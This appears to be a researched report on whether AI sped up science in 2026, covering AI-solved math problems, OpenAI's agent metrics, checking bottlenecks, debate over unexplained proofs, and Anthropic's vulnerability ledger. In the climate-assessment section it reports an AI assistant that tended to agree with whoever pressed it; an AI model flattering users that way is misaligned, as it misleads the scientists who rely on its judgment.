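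These results are only a rough guide to the AI of 2026. Most of the tools that Hao and colleagues studied did one narrow task that a scientist had chosen, such as sorting images or predicting a number from a table. They found similar results for papers that used language models, but they call that analysis preliminary. An agent that can read the literature, write code and plan an experiment depends less on a single large data set, so it might not narrow research in the same way.

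Citations are also an imperfect measure of how much scientists have learned, because a method may be cited for being fashionable rather than useful. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) found in *Translating AI into scientific impact* that papers outside computer science generally received more citations if they drew on AI research, though the gain varied greatly between fields. The gain was proportionally largest for institutions with intermediate expertise in AI, not for the leading ones.

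Protein structures are one of the few results in laboratory science that can be counted clearly. In 2022 DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. No earlier method had come close to this pace, but the gain was a one-off. The predictions covered nearly every protein that biologists had catalogued, so further growth depends on how fast they find new ones. Biologists also still have to find out by experiment what each protein does in a living cell and whether a drug that binds to it will help patients.

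### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Results, as opposed to papers, are easiest to count in mathematics, because a correct proof settles a question permanently and software such as Lean can check every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the blogger djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was resolved. AI, or people who relied heavily on it, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined. A full year at this pace would bring 64 solutions, compared with a previous record of four, and more than 60 times the average for 1992 to 2025.

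OpenAI's *Milestone* page dates the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points to 20 May. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Forty-two percent came with complete Lean proofs.

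The most striking result in the October release concerned the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from an ever-narrower region along the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

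These proofs sharply reduced the possible error in predictions of how many primes lie below a given number. For primes below 10²⁴, the October result limits the error to roughly 10²¹, and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹², a billion times less.

The jump is also large under a ranking that doesn't rely on how often papers mention a problem, a measure that favours old and famous questions. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare pairs and judge which is more important. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release included results on 90 of those 500 problems. Language models may be poor judges of importance, but under two very different rankings, AI resolved, or at least made progress on, a substantial share of the leading problems within a few months.

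A minority of the results are counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the proportion in the October release at 21%.

### What the count leaves out

The number of solved problems depends partly on how hard people try. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 of them changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing, so a well-organised list can raise the count by itself. AI companies also have an incentive to concentrate on famous problems, so progress on the top 100 may overstate progress across mathematics. But mathematicians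 had strong incentives to solve the top 100 too, and in their best year they solved four.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI deserves the credit for a discovery. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a benchmark of open problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It rejected one case because an author said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Credit matters less for measuring the rate of discovery than for comparing people with machines, because the rate rises whether AI does all the work or only helps.

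Failures are a more important omission. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, although the zeta function proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost including failures was between about $1,000 and $11,000 per result. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary, but the model could not get results on most of the problems.

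Some of the new results are already leading to others. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function proof. Another paper relies on two further results from the release to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes how a technique from his own work appeared in solutions to two very different problems, and calls the solutions deeply creative. Specialists find it difficult to combine distant ideas, which may be one reason AI found so much in the existing literature.

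None of this has yet had much effect outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use to analyse signals. Going by the formula alone, it would reduce the work of transforming a billion data points by less than one part in a trillion. It matters to theorists because it shows that an improvement is possible at all. An economist who measures ideas by productivity would not yet have recorded any acceleration.

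A count of results also doesn't show whether the methods behind them are new. One example is the search for elliptic curves of high rank. The elliptic curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5, from which one can generate infinitely many others in fractions. The rank is the number of independent solutions of this kind, so here it is 1. Noam Elkies found a curve with a rank of at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024.

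One step in 18 years is slow, and AI could speed up the search just by testing far more candidate curves with existing techniques. Progress would then look rapid if measured by new records, even though there would be almost no new methods.

### Automated work inside OpenAI

AI companies also measure how much of their own research they have automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that coding agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the agents may not have been the main cause.

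OpenAI published new figures in November in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises. The table combines figures from the two reports. The success rates are for tasks that agents completed without human help, and the amounts are what the agents' work would have cost at OpenAI's public prices.

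| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Choosing more suitable tasks would have raised success rates even if the agents had not improved, while choosing harder tasks would mean the figures understate the agents' improvement. The rise in spending is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects a move to more expensive models.

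From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Very little of their work was high-level planning. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, so it expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

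In OpenAI's survey of its researchers, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. By that estimate, a team with agents is worth about as much overall as one without them that has 1.7 times the staff or 1.4 times the computing power. This benefit is large, but much smaller than it would be if a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a person's. The agents run for 3.1 days for every human day, so the team would then be worth more than one with four times the staff.

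In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the internal figures also undermine influential forecasts of rapid acceleration. Those forecasts are based on how long a task AI can complete with a given reliability. Naam calculates that, on the benchmark trend, the best models could complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80% reliability by September 2026. The equivalent figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

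The 12-minute limit conflicts less with the table than it seems to, because the two measures use different standards. Reliability seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at two to four hours. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if a researcher can quickly check its work and try again. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that benchmarks overstate how much companies can leave agents to work alone, but weaker evidence that agents are not speeding up research. He also notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were accelerating AI progress.

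### One-off gain, higher rate or acceleration?

The sudden rise in solved mathematical problems could come from clearing a backlog. Suppose mathematicians pose 200 new problems a year that are as hard as the 4,000 OpenAI used. After solving 372 in its first pass, a model that never improved would solve about 19 a year. If each year's new model could instead solve another tenth of the original list, solutions would continue at a constant rate of about 400 a year until the backlog ran out after about nine years. After that, problems could not be solved faster than they were posed, so sustained growth would require people or machines to pose them at an increasing rate.

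There is some evidence that AI has already raised the rate of discovery more than once. According to The Brief (2026), a system described in May 2026 solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem. By October, OpenAI's model was producing hundreds of results, some of them far more important, at an apparently similar cost per success. Different researchers built the two systems and chose the problems, so the comparison is not controlled. But better models seem to explain more of the progress during 2026 than increased spending does.

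To find out whether the improvement continues, researchers could give each new model a new set of problems and the same amount of computing power. If the gain was a one-off, the number of solutions would soon stop rising. If each model solved more than the last, AI would be getting more productive at research, not just doing more of it. The problems would have to be new because the easiest old ones would already have been solved, and models might have read the solutions to others. They would also have to be similarly important, since AI could pose and solve any number of trivial ones.

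The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. The more informative measure is how quickly the agents become reliable on longer and less familiar tasks. OpenAI would also need to know how much faster its models improve for a given amount of computing power. The median researcher's use of agents rose by 62% between September and October, and a company that increases its inputs so quickly should produce more even if its research methods have not improved.

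For papers, the test is whether growth returns to about 5% a year once nearly everyone uses language models. Finding out will take much longer for laboratory sciences. A new drug usually spends years in clinical trials, so even if the models of 2026 are much better at choosing which drugs to test, approvals might not rise until the 2030s.

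## Can people check, understand and use results as fast as AI produces them?

In most fields, people cannot yet keep up with the results AI produces. AI has made claims much easier to produce, but people still do most of the checking, testing, interpreting and applying. Mathematics is a partial exception, because software can check a formal proof without human help. Whether AI has raised the rate of discovery therefore depends on whether a result counts as knowledge as soon as it is produced, or only once it has been checked, understood or used.

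### Claims have become cheaper to produce than to check

Until recently, writing a plausible scientific paper took expertise and a lot of time, which discouraged people from submitting careless ones. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. Ma calls the likely result "epistemic pollution", a build-up of papers, surveys and reviews that look sound but are unreliable.

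There are already signs that people can't check results as fast as AI produces them. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before submission, because AI had made them so easy to write. Ma also cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

The amount of reliable research can still rise while this happens. Suppose a field receives 1,000 papers a year, and its reviewers have just enough time to check them all. AI then triples the number of papers and halves the time each check takes. Reviewers can now check 2,000 papers a year, twice as many as before, but another 1,000 go unchecked, so a reader who picks a paper at random has less reason to trust it.

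Ma doubts that better AI alone would solve the problem. Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. Ma also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while someone still has to check each paper separately. This argument is weaker than the first, because a better checking program could also run on every paper. In the benchmarks Ma cites, automated checkers catch too few serious errors to work as a filter, but models have improved so quickly that those results may already be out of date.

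Papers are slow to check partly because of how people write them. An author knows which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, but prose leaves many of these connections unstated, so every reader has to work them out again. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer can check one link at a time. If a blueprint took an author 20 hours to prepare and saved each reader two, it would save time overall once more than ten people had checked the paper. Ma has built only a prototype, and an AI system could presumably produce a plausible but false blueprint too.

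### What software can check

Ma took the idea from mathematicians, who use a similar tool to break long theorems into small claims before translating them into Lean. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. For the results in OpenAI's October release that came with complete Lean proofs, nobody had to read the arguments line by line to know they were valid.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a careless translation of a statement about division could be provable for a reason unrelated to the original question. But reading a one-page statement is much quicker than checking a hundred-page proof, so formal proof removes most of the effort that Ma describes.

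Models can also look for errors in proofs written in ordinary language. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as decisive, because their errors are not independent. If three models each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same errors.

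Checking is hardest for questions that neither a proof nor a repeatable experiment can settle. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, call these questions verification-poor. Their example is the stability of the ocean currents that carry heat across the Atlantic. Scientists can't run repeated experiments on these currents, so they have to weigh conflicting observations and models and agree on a judgment.

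Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini model to write an assessment of this question. They spent about 46 hours in total and estimated that comparable work would usually take 100 to 200 hours, which implies the assistant made them two to four times faster. But the study had no comparison group, its log could miss work done outside the tool, and the scientists were among its authors. Their impressions varied widely, and 38% of those surveyed thought they had worked at least seven times faster.

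The scientists contributed 58% of the final report and had to correct the assistant's errors, including muddled references and a tendency to agree with whoever pressed it. In a field like this, people who understand the subject check results by judging them, so a limit on human understanding also limits knowledge.

### Why experiments may become the limit

Claims about the physical world usually need testing as well. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, argues that as AI makes it quicker to propose hypotheses, evaluation and physical feedback become the main bottleneck. A system that searches for better computer code can run and score each candidate immediately, but one that designs proteins has to wait for a laboratory to make and test them, or rely on another model's predictions. These predictions are faster than laboratory tests but can mislead. In one study Ding cites, AlphaFold 3 produced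 a substantial proportion of false positives when researchers used it to screen protein designs.

Automated laboratories can shorten the wait for experimental results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two early examples from Ross King's own research. Adam, a robotic system for studying yeast genes, stored competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each. King calls it the first machine to make new scientific discoveries this way. Its successor, Eve, screened chemical compounds for early drug development. Today's "self-driving" laboratories repeat much the same cycle, using the results of each round to determine the next.

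Suppose each round of an experiment takes ten days. Researchers spend six days on analysis, planning and preparation, and then the cells take four days to grow. If automation eliminated the six days of human work, the laboratory could complete 2.5 times as many rounds a year. Further intelligence would not make the cells grow faster, so their growth time would limit the number of rounds. In the growth models, a few tasks that resist automation can hold back a whole economy in the same way.

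Choosing experiments well can save more time than using fast robots. If there are 1,000 possible explanations for a result, a laboratory that tests one per round will need about 500 rounds on average, while one that can rule out half the remaining explanations each round will need only ten. If the tests are cheap, the laboratory could also run all 1,000 in a single round. In one project Ding describes, researchers made about 776,000 measurements of how stable folded proteins are, under consistent conditions. But none of these methods shortens a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

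Laboratories could also learn more from the experiments they already run. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so models don't learn which conditions fail. Ding cites a study in which researchers trained a model on records that included failed attempts at hydrothermal synthesis, a way of making materials in hot water under pressure. The conditions the model recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. That halves the failure rate, but reduces the average number of attempts per success only from 1.28 to 1.12.

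Ding proposes a network of automated laboratories that would immediately share every result, including failures and anomalies. A failed experiment in one field could then suggest a hypothesis in another before anyone publishes a paper about it. The network doesn't exist yet. King believes that machines can already automate each component of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, consider self-driving laboratories to be at an early stage and point out that many disciplines rely on hands-on skills that nobody can fully write down. Both views could be right, since a robot that mixes battery electrolytes may be of little use to a field ecologist.

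### Verified and understood findings

A result can pass every check without anyone knowing why it is true. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) therefore distinguishes between verified and understood findings. A verified finding has passed a check the research community accepts, such as a replication or a formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and challenge, with skills they maintain without depending on a particular AI system.

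Understanding in this sense belongs to a community, so no single person has to grasp everything. Heidari and Mohseni expect the share of verified findings that people understand to fall if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it. People would not necessarily understand less, however. Suppose researchers in a field used to verify 100 results a year and understand 80 of them. If AI raises the number verified to 1,000 a year and researchers understand 160 of them, the share drops from 80% to 16%, but understanding grows twice as fast as before.

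Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and whether an argument relies on results that nobody can explain. They also propose that funders pay researchers to explain such results, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong and those that many other findings depend on. They disclose their own use of AI in detail, including that Anthropic's model Claude used Mohseni's outline to draft the section distinguishing results that someone can explain from those that nobody can.

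They make their case on the assumption that AI is already better than people at the core tasks of science, and they answer several objections:

- **Waiting for an explanation could cost lives.** They reply that their proposal doesn't prevent anyone from using a treatment that works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation, and the same is still true of lithium. They concede that money spent on explaining treatments that already work is not available for finding new ones. In exceptional emergencies, they would let researchers put off the work of understanding altogether, if a democratic process approved it.
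- **Scientists already rely on experts they can't check.** Heidari and Mohseni answer that in those cases a person somewhere understands the claim and can be questioned about it. If only an AI system can explain a result, the community has no such person.
- **AI systems could count as members of the community.** They reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it.
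- **Science loses understanding all the time.** Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. But when people stopped doing such tasks in the past, specialists and toolmakers usually kept the understanding. AI can take over a whole line of research, including the checks that would reveal its mistakes.

The reply about AI as a member of the community nearly assumes its conclusion, because someone who thinks a machine's understanding could serve human ends would reject its premise. Heidari and Mohseni's practical argument is stronger. People can't confirm that AI systems are reliable by relying entirely on AI systems, so someone needs to understand enough to check them independently. They accept that this argument would matter less if people could verify that the systems were safe and shared human aims.

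In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this counted as a proof, but eventually accepted it, partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. An AI-generated proof, by contrast, may come without a strategy that any human understands.

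### The Fields medallists and their critics

Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs are worth. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

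The medallists argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until they could put them in a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies release solutions faster than people can do this, the ideas will never become part of mathematics and students will no longer learn the skills this process taught. They accept that AI could also speed up understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

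More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. He later understood the topic much better than if he had only been taught it. But he did not sign, because some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, and he did not want to suggest their attitude was wrong.

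In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects that mathematicians already rely routinely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages and is too large for any one person. He argues that formally verified AI proofs would likewise expand the mathematical toolkit, and that truths can be useful even if nobody understands them. His argument seems right for knowledge, though not for understanding.

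Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher writing in the same publication, agrees with the medallists that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems without learning to explain them. He adds that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for publishing results, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

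AI can already explain some mathematics, and Idrissi uses it to learn about unfamiliar topics. Programmers have long had to make sense of other people's code, and research on how they do it might help further, because a Lean proof can be read as a kind of program. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes this research could make AI's proofs easier to follow.

People still have to absorb explanations, and they do so slowly. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) imagines a machine that solves important problems, writes beautiful explanations and asks good questions of its own. People would still have to learn what it had found, so he expects more need for human mathematicians. Help from AI can also weaken the skills people need to understand and check results. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming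 library. Those who had AI assistance later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they had not saved a significant amount of time.

At the rate American academics reported reading articles in 2012, one person would need almost three years to read the 722 papers in the October release. But Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that the United States alone has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, or 11 for every paper. They could probably absorb one such release if they thought it worth their time, though not one every month. Braverman thinks a central part of their job is deciding which results deserve that attention, now that the difficulty of a proof no longer determines this.

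It is too early to know whether the medallists' fear will come true. One test would be to count how many of the October results have a simpler proof or are taught in graduate courses after five or ten years. If AI helps to write the textbooks, that could happen sooner than it did for the great theorems of the 20th century.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Software security shows how far apart discovery and use can be. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find software flaws that attackers can exploit. Finding a flaw protects no one until a maintainer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software, so anyone can follow them from one stage to the next.

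The security firm VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Poireault (2026) also reported on the ledger in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

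EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives figures for the stages in between, which the table combines with VulnCheck's. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's dashboard of 26 August and VulnCheck's update of 8 September.

| Stage | August–September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 26,153 | 37,966 | 45% |
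| Reviewed by people outside Anthropic | 5,008 | 6,376 | 27% |
| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 | 31% |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | 7% |

Reviewers got through about 20 candidate vulnerabilities a day between late August and early November. At that pace, they would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was how many findings people could validate.

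Anthropic responded by letting projects skip this stage. Projects that join its *OSS Scanner* receive the models' reports without human review, which speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to do the checking. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, with nine still to assess. They accepted 24% of the reports they had judged, compared with the 94% that Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed. Curl may be unusual, and its maintainers may define vulnerabilities more strictly, but the gap suggests that human review still matters.

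The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to the company. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. By 30 November, maintainers had fixed 629 flaws, almost three times the earlier count but only 12% of the 5,087 reported across 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

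The same article reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These may be less serious or easier to fix than the flaws in the ledger, but the difference suggests that an organisation can fix flaws much faster when it controls the software and pays people to repair it. Maintainers' time is scarce partly because hardly anyone pays for it, so money or AI-written fixes might ease this bottleneck sooner than one caused by the limits of human understanding.

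Delays become more dangerous as AI improves, because a flaw that one model can find is easier for someone else to find too. Anthropic gave this as its reason for shortening the time before it publishes details, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months, although some of that may reflect better record-keeping.

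The table shows three quite different growth rates for knowledge of software flaws that autumn. The number of possible flaws rose by 45%, but many of those were still unchecked. The number of confirmed flaws, which come closest to knowledge because people can rely on them, rose by 31%. If a discovery counts only once it has made software safer, the recorded increase was 7%. The stage at which a result counts as knowledge matters even more in mathematics. A formally verified theorem is knowledge on the day the software accepts the proof, but students may not understand it for years, and its first practical use could be decades away.
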